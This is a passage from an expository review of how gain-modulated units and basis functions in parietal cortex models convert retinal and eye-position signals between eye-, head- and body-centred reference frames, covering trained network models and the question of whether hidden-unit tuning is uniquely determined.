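because both sides add up the same four terms. The imaginary head-centred unit used earlier breaks this rule. Its response is 20 to a light at 0° on the retina with the eyes straight ahead. It is also 20 to a light 20° right on the retina with the eyes 20° left, since both lights are straight ahead of the head. If the two eye positions are swapped, each light is 20° to one side of the head and the response is only 10. The two sides of the equation come to 40 and 20. A network therefore needs a layer in between that combines the signals nonlinearly.

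### Reading two frames from one set of units

Pouget and Sejnowski, in *Spatial Representations in the Parietal Cortex May Use Basis Functions*, proposed in 1994 that gain-modulated neurons form this layer. Basis functions are a set of functions whose weighted sums can approximate many other functions. Sines and cosines are the familiar example. If $S$ stands for the sensory signals and $P$ for the posture signals, a motor command $M$ is approximately

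$$M(S,P)\approx\sum_i c_i\,B_i(S,P)$$

Once the units $B_i$ exist, a different command needs only a different list of weights $c_i$. The proposed units multiply a bell-shaped function of retinal position by a sigmoid function of eye position:

$$B_i(x,e)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\times\frac{1}{1+e^{-(e-e_i)/t}}$$

The base $e$ in the second factor is the usual mathematical constant. Each unit has its own preferred retinal position $x_i$ and an eye position $e_i$ at which its gain is halfway between its minimum and maximum.

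Pouget and Sejnowski (1997), in *Spatial Transformations in the Parietal Cortex Using Basis Functions*, simulated 121 units, one for each combination of 11 preferred retinal positions, spaced 12° apart, and 11 gain midpoints, spaced 8° apart. They trained one output unit to produce a bell-shaped head-centred receptive field and another to produce a bell-shaped eye-centred one. Training used 441 combinations of retinal and eye position and adjusted only the weights from the 121 units to the outputs, until the outputs were on average within 3% of the correct values.

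The same 121 units therefore supply both frames through the same kind of weighted sum. Each unit has an eye-centred receptive field, with a displacement index of 0, but the population as a whole is no more eye-centred than head-centred. A tuning curve can show the frame of one unit, but not which frames later units can read out from the population.

The exact shape of the units' response functions does not matter much. Pouget and Sejnowski replaced the sigmoid with a gain that is zero up to a threshold and then rises linearly, and got the same results. They prove that two conditions are necessary, though not sufficient: the response must depend nonlinearly on each signal, and the two signals must interact nonlinearly. Units that add a bell-shaped retinal response to a sigmoid eye response fail, because a weighted sum of such units is a function of $x$ plus a function of $e$. Units that multiply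 a bell-shaped retinal response by a linear gain also fail, because at any fixed retinal position their weighted sum is linear in eye position, whereas a head-centred unit's response must be bell-shaped.

Basalyga and Salinas, in *When Response Variability Increases Neural Network Robustness to Synaptic Noise*, describe a larger version with 400 gain-modulated units and 25 head-centred outputs. The average firing rate of unit $i$ is

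$$\bar r_i = r_{\max}\,f_i(x)\,\big(1-D_m+D_m\,g_i(e)\big)+r_B$$

where $f_i$ is the retinal tuning curve, $g_i$ a sigmoid of eye position and $r_B$ a background rate. The modulation depth $D_m$ is 0.9, so eye position can reduce a unit's gain to about a tenth of its maximum but never to zero. With weights calculated by least squares, the 25 outputs form a single hill of activity centred on the target's direction relative to the head.

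In the same model, such a readout can be fragile. When Basalyga and Salinas deleted 30% of the weights at random, the typical error was about 10 units on a scale spanning 50. When they calculated the weights with the right amount of random variation in the sensory responses, the same deletion produced an error of only about 2. The variation favours many small weights over a few large ones, so each lost connection does less harm. A population can thus contain information about head-centred position even if a particular set of readout weights is sensitive to damage.

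Learning the weights is comparatively easy, because only one layer has to change. Salinas and Abbott (1995), in *Transfer of coded information from sensory to motor networks*, asked how sensory and motor populations come to match, so that activity representing a target's location leads to an accurate movement towards it. According to Pouget and Sejnowski, this work shows that simple rules based on the correlation between the activity of connected neurons are enough to learn the weights. The gain-modulated layer does not have to be specific to the task, since the same units serve any outputs added later.

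### The linear account and its predictions

An older proposal has each neuron report the target's head-centred position along one preferred direction. If $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{e}$ hold the horizontal and vertical components of retinal and eye position, and $\mathbf{w}$ points in the unit's preferred direction, the response is

$$R=\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{e})=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}$$

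The response should therefore be a tilted plane over retinal position and also over eye position, and the two signals should add. Because the same $\mathbf{w}$ multiplies both, a neuron whose response grows as the target moves right on the retina should also respond more as the eyes move right.

The receptive fields in area 7a are the best evidence against this account. They are bell-shaped, sometimes with several peaks, and about 44° across on average, whereas a plane would slope across the whole visual field. Eye position also multiplies the responses of the few neurons with fully mapped receptive fields. There is much less evidence on preferred directions. Pouget and Sejnowski found both a published receptive field and a published gain field for only two cells, and in both the retinal and eye-position preferences were opposite.

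The measured gain fields do not show whether gain is a linear or a sigmoidal function of eye position. About 80% are planar or have a planar component, as the linear account predicts, but each was measured at only nine eye positions, and a sigmoid sampled at nine points can look like a plane. To distinguish the two, Pouget and Sejnowski fitted a plane to each of 174 gain fields and extended it to the eye position where the response would reach zero. For many cells this position was within 40° of straight ahead, inside the normal range of eye movements. A firing rate cannot go below zero, so the gain of those cells must flatten out within that range. The calculation assumes that the plane continues beyond the eye positions tested, and it provides no evidence that gain flattens at high firing rates.

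Andersen and Zipser had also compared the response to the flash with the background activity at each eye position. Pouget and Sejnowski report that 43% of the tested cells fitted a multiplication but not an addition, and another 28% may have shown a more complicated interaction. The other 29% fitted either a linear or a nonlinear interaction. The basis-function account needs only a nonlinear interaction. These results don't show that neurons multiply directly, because summed inputs passed through a sigmoid can look like gain.

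Pouget and Sejnowski accept that the linear account could still hold if later stages average away the nonlinearities, making the overall result linear. They also think a linear code suits operations such as adding or rotating vectors, and so might be useful in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation.

### The number of units

Basis functions are expensive because every combination of signals needs its own unit. If the network needs $n_1$ values to cover the first signal, $n_2$ to cover the second and so on, the number of units is

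$$N=n_1\times n_2\times\cdots\times n_k$$

With 11 values per signal, two signals need 121 units and three need 1,331. Covering the horizontal and vertical components of retinal, eye and head position would take $11^6$ units, or about 1.8 million. This growth is called the curse of dimensionality.

Pouget and Sejnowski suggest several ways to reduce the number of basis functions. If the brain needs only certain outputs, it does not have to cover the whole space of inputs evenly. It can also combine some signals. A parietal neuron's preferred directions for eye position and head position are often correlated, which makes sense if later areas need only their sum, the direction of gaze. The brain could also divide the work among several areas, each with basis functions for two or three reference frames.

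A network trained on one task may use far fewer hidden units than a general basis set, because its units have to support only the outputs in training. Those units may be useless for a new output, so finding gain fields in a trained network is not enough to show that it has a general-purpose basis set. A direct test is to freeze the hidden units and fit new readout weights for an output the network was not trained on.

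### The smallest case

With cosines, two gain-modulated units are enough to produce a head-centred output exactly. Suppose the required response is $\cos(x+e)$, which is greatest when the target is straight ahead of the head. A standard identity gives

$$\cos(x+e)=\cos x\cos e-\sin x\sin e$$

Each product on the right is a pure gain unit. Unit $A=\cos x\cos e$ has the retinal tuning curve $\cos x$ and the gain $\cos e$, and unit $B=\sin x\sin e$ has the tuning curve $\sin x$ and the gain $\sin e$. The output unit weights $A$ by 1 and $B$ by −1. For a target 30° right on the retina with the eyes 20° right, $A$ is 0.814 and $B$ is 0.171. The difference is 0.643, which is the cosine of 50°.

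The output's preferred retinal position moves by the same angle as the eyes, in the opposite direction, although neither hidden unit's curve moves along the retina. $B$'s gain changes sign as the eyes cross the centre, but its response is still fully separable.

Two more products allow the output to peak at any head-centred direction $h$, because

$$\cos(x+e-h)=\cos h\,\cos(x+e)+\sin h\,\sin(x+e)$$

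and $\sin(x+e)=\sin x\cos e+\cos x\sin e$. A narrower curve needs cosines of higher frequency as well. A symmetrical bell centred on straight ahead is a constant plus a weighted sum of terms $\cos n(x+e)$ for $n=1,2,3$ and so on, and each term again splits into two products:

$$\cos n(x+e)=\cos nx\cos ne-\sin nx\sin ne$$

This is the same trade as in the simulation with 121 units, where a larger set of gain-modulated units can approximate a sharper output.

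### Rotating the two units

Now plot the responses of the two units as a point on a plane, with $A$ on one axis and $B$ on the other. Every combination of $x$ and $e$ gives one point. Rotating all the points by 45° gives two new units:

$$A'=\frac{A-B}{\sqrt2}=\frac{\cos(x+e)}{\sqrt2},\qquad B'=\frac{A+B}{\sqrt2}=\frac{\cos(x-e)}{\sqrt2}$$

$A'$ and $B'$ are pure-shift units, meaning that eye position moves their tuning curves along the retina without changing their peak height. The rotation loses no information because reversing it recovers the original pair, with $A=(A'+B')/\sqrt2$ and $B=(B'-A')/\sqrt2$. A later unit can therefore compute the same weighted sums from either pair.

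| Unit | Response | Effect of eye position | Displacement index | Separability $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | $\cos x\cos e$ | Gain | 0 | 100% |
| $B$ | $\sin x\sin e$ | Gain, with a change of sign | 0 | 100% |
| $A'$ | $\cos(x+e)/\sqrt2$ | Shift against the eyes | 1 | 50% |
| $B'$ | $\cos(x-e)/\sqrt2$ | Shift with the eyes | −1 | 50% |

The values of $S$ are for a grid covering the full circle of both angles. An experimenter who recorded $A$ and $B$ would report two gain fields and no head-centred units. With $A'$ and $B'$, the same experimenter would report one head-centred unit, one unit that shifts the wrong way for a head-centred frame, and no gain modulation. The classification depends on which directions in the plane are the units, even though the two networks could have exactly the same outputs.

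Rotations by other angles give units with both effects. After a rotation by $\varphi$, the first unit's response is

$$\cos\varphi\,\cos x\cos e-\sin\varphi\,\sin x\sin e$$

and for small eye movements its displacement index is close to $\tan\varphi$. With $\varphi=22.5°$, turning the eyes 20° right moves the peak 8.6° left on the retina, an index of 0.43, and lowers it by about 5%. Gain fields and head-centred fields are thus two points on a continuum of codes with the same content.

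### Partly shifting units in networks with feedback

Real neurons also fall in the middle of this continuum. Deneve, Duhamel and Pouget's *A new model of spatial representations in multimodal brain areas* shows a neuron in macaque area VIP whose receptive field moved across the screen by 60% of the change in gaze, giving it a displacement index of 0.4. Across the area, the shifts ranged continuously between the two extremes.

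Deneve and colleagues attribute partly shifting neurons to networks that have to convert between the eye-centred and head-centred frames in both directions, rather than to an unfinished conversion from the first to the second. An animal that sees an object may need to predict where its sound will come from relative to the head, and an animal that hears one may need to predict where its image will fall on the retina.

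Their network has a visual layer arranged by retinal position, an auditory layer arranged by head-centred position and a layer for eye position. All three connect to a two-dimensional hidden layer, and each connection has the same strength in both directions. The wiring builds in the sum of retinal and eye position, because a hidden unit that connects most strongly to retinal position $x_0$ and eye position $e_0$ also connects most strongly to head-centred position $x_0+e_0$.

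The network computes in cycles:

1. The experimenter sets a hill of activity on the input layers, for example on the visual and eye-position layers.
2. Each hidden unit adds up its inputs. The network then squares the total and divides it by a measure of the activity in the layer.
3. The hidden units send their activity back to the three input layers, which square and divide in the same way.
4. The cycle repeats until the activity settles, within two rounds.

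At the end, all three layers have a hill, including the auditory layer, which started empty, and the head-centred position equals the retinal position plus the eye position.

After settling, a hidden unit's response is close to a product of three bell-shaped curves:

$$R\approx G(x-x_0)\,G(e-e_0)\,G(x+e-x_0-e_0)$$

The first curve favours a fixed place on the retina and the last a fixed place relative to the head. If they are equally wide, the peak for a given eye position lies halfway between those two places, at

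$$x^*=x_0-\tfrac12(e-e_0)$$

so the displacement index is 0.5. The peak also becomes lower as the eyes move away from $e_0$. Deneve and colleagues observed this combination of a 50% shift and gain modulation when the visual and auditory connections were equally strong. Making the visual connections stronger moved the index towards 0, and making the auditory ones stronger moved it towards 1.

The ratio had no effect on how well the network converted positions. In this model, the displacement index measures which sense has the stronger connections, so a unit at 0.5 is not at an earlier stage of the conversion than a unit at 1. The model could reproduce the whole spread of shifts in VIP by varying the ratio from unit to unit, but because it is that flexible, the spread is weak evidence for the model.

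The shift depends on feedback. At first, a hidden unit receives only visual and eye-position input, and a unit that only adds them cannot move its peak along the retina. The head-centred term arrives only after the auditory layer becomes active. Experimenters who test such a network should therefore measure the tuning curves at every cycle, because the same unit may have a gain field at first and a partial shift later.

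### Are the axes arbitrary?

If rotation changes the tuning curves but not the output, single-unit tuning might be an accident of training. For linear networks this worry is justified. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function. The hidden responses are $\mathbf{h}=\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{x}$ and the outputs $\mathbf{W}_2\mathbf{h}$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is now the list of all inputs. Inserting any invertible matrix $\mathbf{Q}$ and its inverse changes every hidden response and none of the outputs:

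$$(\mathbf{W}_2\mathbf{Q}^{-1})(\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{W}_1)=\mathbf{W}_2\mathbf{W}_1$$

Braun and colleagues derived all the sets of weights that solve a given task perfectly, and found that these solutions allow almost any hidden representation. In one task, where the network had to link items to their places in a hierarchy, they found perfect solutions whose hidden responses, plotted together, form the shape of an elephant.

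Limiting the size of the weights removes much of this freedom. Some perfect solutions minimise the sum of squared hidden responses and squared readout weights. For these solutions, the training data fully determine the similarity matrix, which contains the dot product of the hidden responses to every pair of inputs. The data also determine this matrix for the perfect solutions with the smallest weights overall, but it is generally a different matrix. Random noise in the weights also favours the first group of solutions, because the expected error grows with the same sum that they minimise. Noise in the inputs does not favour them, and neither does the need to perform well on new data.

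Even a fixed similarity matrix leaves the tuning curves undetermined, because rotating the population responses does not change any dot product. For example, the cosine pairs $A,B$ and $A',B'$ have the same similarity matrix and the same sum of squared responses. Reading out $\cos(x+e)$ takes weights of 1 and −1 from the first pair and $\sqrt2$ and 0 from the second, so the squared weights sum to 2 in both cases. Limiting the squared responses or the squared weights therefore gives no reason to prefer gain or shift.

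Braun and colleagues also altered a nonlinear network that had learned to classify images of handwritten digits. Its hidden layer had 1,024 ReLU units, each of which outputs zero if its total input is negative and the total itself otherwise. They changed the network's weights until the hidden responses to 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image.

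This shows that strange solutions exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Networks trained from small initial weights had hidden responses that reflected the task, and Braun and colleagues needed a special optimisation procedure to produce the elephants. Their mathematical analysis deliberately leaves out the learning algorithm. For an ordinarily trained network, the worry therefore applies mainly to rotations, which common training penalties do not rule out in the linear case.

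### When responses cannot be negative

Firing rates cannot be negative, which rules out any rotation that pushes a response below zero. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, prove that this constraint can determine the tuning curves up to the order of the units. They start from a set of non-negative responses with the optimal similarity matrix, meaning the one that solves the task with the lowest penalty on activity and weights. Any other optimal code with the same matrix must be a rotation or reflection of these responses. If the tuning curves are different enough, the only rotations and reflections that keep every response non-negative are those that reorder the units.

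A simple case shows why. Suppose that for each unit there is a stimulus that activates only that unit. The population responses to these stimuli are orthogonal, and a rotation keeps them orthogonal. If the rotated responses are also non-negative, no unit can be active in more than one of them. There are as many of these responses as units, so each must activate exactly one unit, and the rotation only reorders the units.

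The theorem covers cases without such convenient stimuli. Plot each stimulus as a point, with one axis per unit, and wrap the points in the smallest shape that has no dents. For each unit there is a wall where its response is zero. The theorem has two conditions:

- The shape must contain an ellipsoid that is centred on the average response and just touches every wall. Many ellipsoids fit this description, and one inside the shape is enough.
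- Consider all flat surfaces through the origin that touch this ellipsoid and have every point on one side. The walls must be the only such surfaces.

The points, one for each stimulus, must be spread widely enough that any rotation makes at least one response negative. Two units with responses of (1,1), (2,1) and (1,2) to three stimuli do not meet this requirement. Both units respond to every stimulus, so one can rotate the points by up to about 27° in either direction without making any response negative, and each rotation gives different tuning curves.

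Dorrell and colleagues apply the conditions to place cells, neurons that respond when an animal is at a certain location. Two simulated place cells satisfy the conditions when their fields are well separated. When the fields overlap too much, the cells don't satisfy them, and a rotation gives two quite different tuning curves with the same similarity matrix. Grid cells respond at the points of a regular lattice and form groups, called modules, that have different lattice spacings. Two grid cells from different modules satisfy the conditions unless one lattice frequency is close to a whole-number multiple of the other.

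The lower limit also makes one cosine pair better than the other if activity is penalized. Suppose $x$ and $e$ vary independently and evenly over the full circle. $A$ and $B$ both fall as low as −1, so each needs a baseline of 1 to stay non-negative. $A'$ and $B'$ fall only to −0.71, so each needs a baseline of 0.71. The average squared response, summed over the two units, is then 2.5 for the gain pair and 1.5 for the shift pair. A later unit can cancel the baselines with its bias, so the shift pair supports the same computation with 40% less squared activity. If the eyes turn only 20° to either side, $B$ needs a much smaller baseline, the totals become 1.62 and 1.5, and the reduction drops to 7%. Which axes are better therefore depends on the activity penalty and the range of the inputs as well as on the task.

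The theorem has limits that matter for trained networks:

- It applies to codes that are optimal for a stated cost, and training may stop somewhere else. The proof that every locally optimal similarity matrix is also globally optimal requires more units than stimuli.
- Checking conditions of this kind is often NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast enough for large problems.
- Dorrell and colleagues prove that the conditions are sufficient and only conjecture that they are necessary, so a set of tuning curves that fails them could still be unique.

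### How a nonlinear function favours some axes

Artificial networks often apply their nonlinear function to each unit separately, which can also make them favour certain axes. Suppose two units have summed inputs of 1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 1 and 0, and a 45° rotation then gives 0.71 and 0.71. Rotating first gives 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the results differ, the next layer cannot simply undo a rotation applied before ReLU.

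In a ReLU network, one can still reorder the units, or multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, without changing the network's output. These changes only relabel a unit or rescale its tuning curve, so they don't affect the curve's preferred input, displacement index or separability. Braun and colleagues also list changes that add units. A unit whose outgoing weights are zero can have any tuning curve without affecting the output, so an experimenter should check a unit's outgoing weights before interpreting its tuning.

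Penalties can also favour particular axes. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* points out that every common penalty except the sum of squares breaks rotational symmetry. For the head-centred cosine output, the absolute readout weights sum to 2 with the gain pair and 1.41 with the shift pair, so a penalty on absolute weights would favour the shift pair even if responses could be negative. None of these influences guarantees that each unit represents one meaningful variable, and a network with more features than units may store them in superposition.

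The same paper gives an example in which tuning reveals a network's algorithm. The task is a version of the XOR problem, where a point's label depends on whether two coordinates match, so no straight line can separate the labels. A third coordinate separates the two classes by a distance $\Delta$. When $\Delta$ is large, a ReLU network represents the four points with two hidden units that respond to the third coordinate. When $\Delta$ is small, it uses four hidden units, each of which responds to one point. The network classifies the points correctly either way, but the tuning curves immediately show which algorithm it uses. This is an unusually favourable case, since there are only four inputs and both algorithms were known in advance.

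## Networks trained to combine vision with posture or context

Pouget and Sejnowski wrote the gain fields into their 121 units by hand and trained only the readout. A few years earlier, David Zipser and Richard Andersen had instead fixed a network's inputs and desired outputs and let a learning procedure set every weight in between. They then tested the hidden units much as Andersen's laboratory had tested neurons in area 7a. Zipser recalls that in January 1987 he was training a network to add two vectors, retinal position and eye position, and had not expected its hidden units to look like neurons.

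### The network of 1988

Andersen and Zipser describe a network with 104 inputs. A hundred form a 10 × 10 retina of units with bell-shaped receptive fields, whose centres are spaced 8° apart. The other four encode eye position, two for horizontal and two for vertical. In each pair, one unit's activity rises as the eyes turn and the other's falls.

Both input formats imitate neurons in area 7a. The retinal units represent neurons whose response to light does not depend on eye position, and the eye-position units represent neurons that respond to eye position alone. In a sample of 30 eye-position neurons, firing rate varied roughly linearly with eye position. The summed activity of the 30 looked more like a square function, so Andersen and Zipser ran the network with linear eye-position inputs and with squared ones, and could not tell the results apart.

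Every input connects to every hidden unit, and the hidden units connect to the outputs. The simulations whose gain fields are shown have nine hidden units. Hidden and output units each apply a sigmoid function to their summed input.

The learning procedure needs a correct answer for each training example, and there were two formats for it:

- **Monotonic.** Each output rises or falls steadily with the target's head-centred position. Zipser (1989), in *The Back Propagation Technique For Modeling Cortical Computation*, describes this as the eye position that would bring the target to the centre of gaze. Retinal position is then zero, so eye position equals head-centred position.
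- **Gaussian.** Each output has a bell-shaped receptive field at a fixed place relative to the head. This is the retinal position the target would have if the eyes pointed straight ahead.

An animal could supply the correct monotonic output itself by looking at the target and using its own eye-position signal as the training signal. There was also a physiological reason to try both monotonic and Gaussian outputs. *Coordinate transformations in the representation of spatial information* (Andersen, Snyder and colleagues, 1993) explains that one could object to the Gaussian version because recordings did not routinely find neurons like its outputs. Activity that varies steadily with position is common in the brain's eye-movement centres.

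Training started from random weights. On each trial the network received a random pair of retinal and eye positions, and the procedure subtracted the network's output from the correct output to get the error. Backpropagation worked backwards through the layers to find how much each weight had contributed to the error, and changed the weights to reduce it. After about 1,000 trials the error was smaller than the 8° spacing of the retinal units, and with long training it fell almost to zero.

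### Matching hidden units to neurons

Andersen and Zipser mapped each hidden unit's receptive field over an area 80° across, at nine eye positions 20° apart. The fields showed no obvious shift on the retina, but the size of the response was a roughly planar function of eye position, so the units had gain fields.

The hidden units' receptive fields were large and often oddly shaped, like those in area 7a. Andersen and Zipser sorted the model and area 7a fields into those with one peak, those with a main peak and smaller ones, and those with several equal peaks. They call the comparison qualitative, and it is weakest for the last class, because trained networks seldom produced such fields. In the version Zipser published in 1989, three of the most complex model fields come from untrained units.

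For the gain fields, the comparison separates the total response to a flash from the evoked response, which is the total minus the background activity at the same eye position. Zipser gives these shares:

| Gain fields | Hidden units, monotonic output | Hidden units, Gaussian output | Area 7a neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total response planar | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Evoked response planar or monotonic | 78% | 36% | 55% |

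The first row is less impressive than it looks. With linear eye-position units, the total input to a hidden unit is

$$\text{net}=v(x)+b_x e_x+b_y e_y+\theta$$

where $v(x)$ is the input from the retina, $e_x$ and $e_y$ are the horizontal and vertical eye positions, $b_x$ and $b_y$ come from the weights, and $\theta$ is the bias. For a fixed retinal position this is a tilted plane over eye position whatever the weights are, so a network with random weights has it too. The sigmoid can bend the plane but cannot put a peak in it. The choice of input format therefore explains much of the planarity.

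About 22% of the recorded neurons had peaked gain fields, which the model did not produce. Andersen and Zipser suggest that these neurons may have no part in the coordinate transformation. A simpler possibility is that they receive nonlinear eye-position signals.

In the second row, the recorded 55% falls between the two versions of the network. A mixture with 45% of its units from the monotonic version would match it exactly, but an adjustable mixture can match any value from 36% to 78%. The evoked response is harder to predict because it is a difference between two points on the sigmoid. Suppose a flash adds 2 to a unit's input and a change of eye position adds 1:

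| Input before the flash | Background activity | Total response | Evoked response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4, rising to −3 | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.12 to 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.22 |
| −1.5, rising to −0.5 | 0.18 to 0.38 | 0.62 to 0.82 | 0.44 to 0.44 |
| 1, rising to 2 | 0.73 to 0.88 | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.22 to 0.10 |

The eye-position signal is the same in every row, but the evoked response grows, stays constant or shrinks depending on where the unit operates on its sigmoid. Andersen and Zipser use this to explain why background activity and visual response change together in some neurons and in opposite directions in others.

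They then divided the neurons with planar total responses into three groups and found a version of the network that resembled each:

- In 28% of these neurons, background and evoked activity changed in parallel. The network mostly behaved this way when training could adjust the biases as well as the weights.
- In 48%, the evoked response changed but the background, usually low, did not. Networks with fixed biases often did this.
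- In 24%, the two changed in different directions while their sum stayed planar. This was typical of the Gaussian output and rarer with the monotonic one.

The modellers infer from this that about half the cells receive inhibition that learning does not adjust, and that the cortex may use both output formats. These are reasonable guesses, but the percentages make the fit look closer than it is, because no single network reproduced them. Instead, the modellers matched each group with the settings that gave the closest resemblance.

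### "About half the neurons"

Zipser claims that his hidden units explained "in considerable detail" how roughly half of the neurons in area 7a behave. In a grant abstract for the follow-up work, listed on the database site Grantome, the claim is instead that the hidden units closely match a class of neurons that makes up about half of the area.

"Accounted for" therefore describes a match between types. A neuron counted if it combined visual and eye-position signals in the way the hidden units do, with a large retinal receptive field and a planar gain field. The phrase does not mean that the network predicted half of the variation in firing rates, or that anyone paired individual neurons with individual hidden units and compared their responses to new stimuli. The other half includes neurons that respond only to light or only to eye position, which correspond to the network's inputs in Zipser's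 scheme and are therefore assumed in the model.

How informative the match is also depends on whether the task required gain fields. The Gaussian output required them, because adding the two signals is not enough to produce a bell-shaped head-centred field. For the monotonic output, the answer is simply $x+e$, which Zipser notes a single layer of linear units can approximate accurately, so the task required neither gain fields nor a network as elaborate as his. Gain fields appeared anyway, because a sigmoid unit that receives both signals will have one unless it stays on the nearly straight part of its curve. In this version, the hidden units' sigmoid response curve explains the gain fields better than the demands of the task do.

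### Learning from a reward

Critics of the model could easily object to backpropagation, since it sends a detailed error signal backwards through every connection and nobody knew how neurons could do that. If gain fields appeared only in networks trained this way, the resemblance to area 7a would be hard to interpret. In *AR-P learning applied to a network model of cortical area 7a*, Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan tested whether gain fields depend on backpropagation by using a rule that gives every unit the same payoff, between 0 and 1, after each trial.

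Their network had 64 retinal inputs and 32 linear eye-position inputs. Each hidden and output unit was binary and turned on with a probability equal to the sigmoid of its summed input. The outputs again had two formats. In one, each unit signalled whether the target lay beyond a boundary at −40°, 0° or 40°. In the other, each unit signalled whether the target lay within 100° of a receptive-field centre. The reward was 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for an error of more than 80°.

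The learning rule is called associative reward-penalty. If $y_i$ is the unit's output (0 or 1), $p_i$ its probability of being on, $y_j$ the signal arriving from unit $j$, and $r$ the payoff, the weight changes by

$$\Delta w_{ij}=\rho\,\big[r\,(y_i-p_i)\,y_j+\lambda\,(1-r)(1-y_i-p_i)\,y_j\big]$$

Typical values were 0.3 for the learning rate $\rho$ and 0.01 for $\lambda$, so the first term does most of the work. It makes the unit more likely to repeat what it has just done, in proportion to the payoff. Let $r_1$ be the average payoff when the unit is on and $r_0$ the average when it is off. Averaging the first term over both outcomes gives

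$$\overline{\Delta w_{ij}}=\rho\,p_i(1-p_i)(r_1-r_0)\,y_j$$

If a unit is on 30% of the time and the payoff averages 0.8 when it is on and 0.6 when it is off, an active connection grows by about 0.013 per trial. Because the unit fires at random, comparing the payoffs with and without firing shows whether firing helps, and this requires no information about any other unit's error.

The network learned the task to any accuracy Mazzoni and colleagues required. Training took about as long as with backpropagation, but the learning curve was much noisier. In about 200 simulations, the network got stuck in a poor solution less than 1% of the time, compared with about 5% for backpropagation. It handled new combinations of retinal and eye position very well if they added up to a head-centred position from the training set. At new head-centred positions it made some errors, though far fewer than before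 training.

They measured tuning by plotting each hidden unit's probability of being on, because a single output of 0 or 1 gives no curve. The overall probability was a largely planar function of eye position, the evoked part varied less regularly, and the receptive fields were large and complex. Their fuller paper, *A more biologically plausible learning rule than backpropagation* (1991), reports that adding a layer between the hidden and output units did not change these results. According to the 1993 review by Andersen and colleagues, networks with several hidden layers had gain fields in every hidden layer.

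Mazzoni and colleagues also moved the trained weights from one kind of network to the other, and accuracy on the training pattern hardly fell. The individual weights differed, but the two training procedures had reached equivalent solutions.

These results show that planar gain fields can arise without backpropagation. They don't separate the effects of the task from those of the inputs and the units, because both networks had linear eye-position inputs, sigmoid hidden units and the same sum to compute. Different kinds of tuning would have been more surprising, because the two learning rules are related. Backpropagation calculates the direction in which the weights should change to improve performance, and the reward rule estimates that direction from random trials. The reward rule still needs a payoff signal from outside the network, which Mazzoni and colleagues suggest the brain could obtain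 from the distance between an object and the end of a reach towards it.

### More postures, senses and frames

A stronger test is to predict a kind of tuning before anyone has recorded it. When the head can turn, body-centred position is the sum of retinal, eye and head position. Andersen and colleagues describe simulations of networks trained on this sum, done before the corresponding experiments. The simulations suggested that parietal neurons should have gain fields for head position as well as eye position, and that a neuron's two gain fields should slope in the same direction, though that direction could vary between neurons.

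Equal slopes for eye and head position are reasonable because the two angles add. If the eyes turn 10° right in the head while the head turns 10° left, a target on the same patch of retina stays in the same place relative to the body. A hidden unit with equal slopes gives the same response before and after these turns. A unit with unequal slopes changes its response, and the output weights have to cancel the change.

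Recordings from area 7a and the lateral intraparietal area agreed with the prediction. About half of the cells with gain fields for eye position had similar gain fields for head position. This is better evidence for the model than the original match, because the simulations came before the recordings.

Andersen and colleagues consider whether the other half of the cells belong to a separate head-centred system. They point out that networks trained only on body-centred outputs often develop some hidden units that carry just retinal and eye signals, so cells with this tuning could contribute to either a head-centred or a body-centred output.

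The same design extends to distance. An animal's eyes turn inwards when it looks at something near, and the angle between their lines of sight is called vergence. Networks trained to locate targets in depth predict gain fields for vergence. Andersen and colleagues cite recordings by Gnadt and Mays from the lateral intraparietal area, in which vergence changed the size of a neuron's visual response but not its preferred disparity (the difference between the positions of the two retinal images).

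Xing and Andersen (2000), in *Models of the Posterior Parietal Cortex Which Perform Multimodal Integration*, varied the outputs systematically. Their networks learned to encode rapid eye movements, called saccades, towards things seen or heard. They trained models with four sets of output maps:

1. An eye-centred map only.
2. A head-centred map only.
3. An eye-centred and a head-centred map.
4. An eye-centred, a head-centred and a body-centred map.

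Combining vision with hearing makes the problem harder because the retinas move with the eyes and the ears move with the head. The network has to add eye position to place a visual target on a head-centred map, and subtract it to place a sound on an eye-centred map. Even the first model therefore needs an eye-position signal.

Xing and Andersen examined the hidden units' receptive fields and gain fields. All the models developed gain fields for eye position, and the model with a body-centred map also developed them for head position. The relationship between a unit's receptive field and its gain field varied with the transformation. One reason may be that some transformations add eye position and others subtract it. A unit that helps compute $x+e$ can usefully combine a preference for targets on the right with a higher gain when the eyes point right, while a unit that helps subtract eye position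 needs the opposite pairing.

Many hidden units coded targets partly in eye-centred and partly in head-centred coordinates. Xing and Andersen attribute this intermediate coding to the gain fields together with the units' nonlinear function, and say it should be expected in any network that converts between frames. Deneve and colleagues also obtained partly shifting units, but through feedback between layers. A neuron's intermediate coding therefore has at least two possible explanations, and one cannot tell them apart from its displacement index alone.

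The models with several output maps resembled parietal neurons better than those with one, which suggests that the parietal cortex serves more than one reference frame. But the model with three maps also had to solve a harder problem than the others, so the models differed in more than the number of frames.

### A context signal that changes the rule

Unlike posture, which is naturally part of the sum, the colour of a light has a meaning that the network must learn. Brozović, Gail and Andersen (2007), in *Gain Mechanisms for Contextually Guided Visuomotor Transformations*, trained networks on a task in which the colour of a fixation point set the rule. A cue flashed briefly on a circle, and the network had to produce a movement direction rotated clockwise from the cue by 0° (blue), 45° (green), 90° (red) or 180° (yellow).

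Eight input units with bell-shaped tuning encoded the cue's direction, and eight output units encoded the direction of the movement. A single context unit encoded the rule as 0.25 for 90°, 0.5 for 0°, 0.75 for 180° and 1 for 45°. These values do not follow the order of the angles, so the network could not just treat the context signal as an angle to add.

Each trial lasted eight time steps. The rule was present throughout, the cue appeared only at the third step, and the network had to hold the answer until the end. The 40 hidden units could do this because they fed back to one another. Brozović and colleagues compared two designs:

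- In network I, the context signal went straight to the hidden units, alongside the cue.
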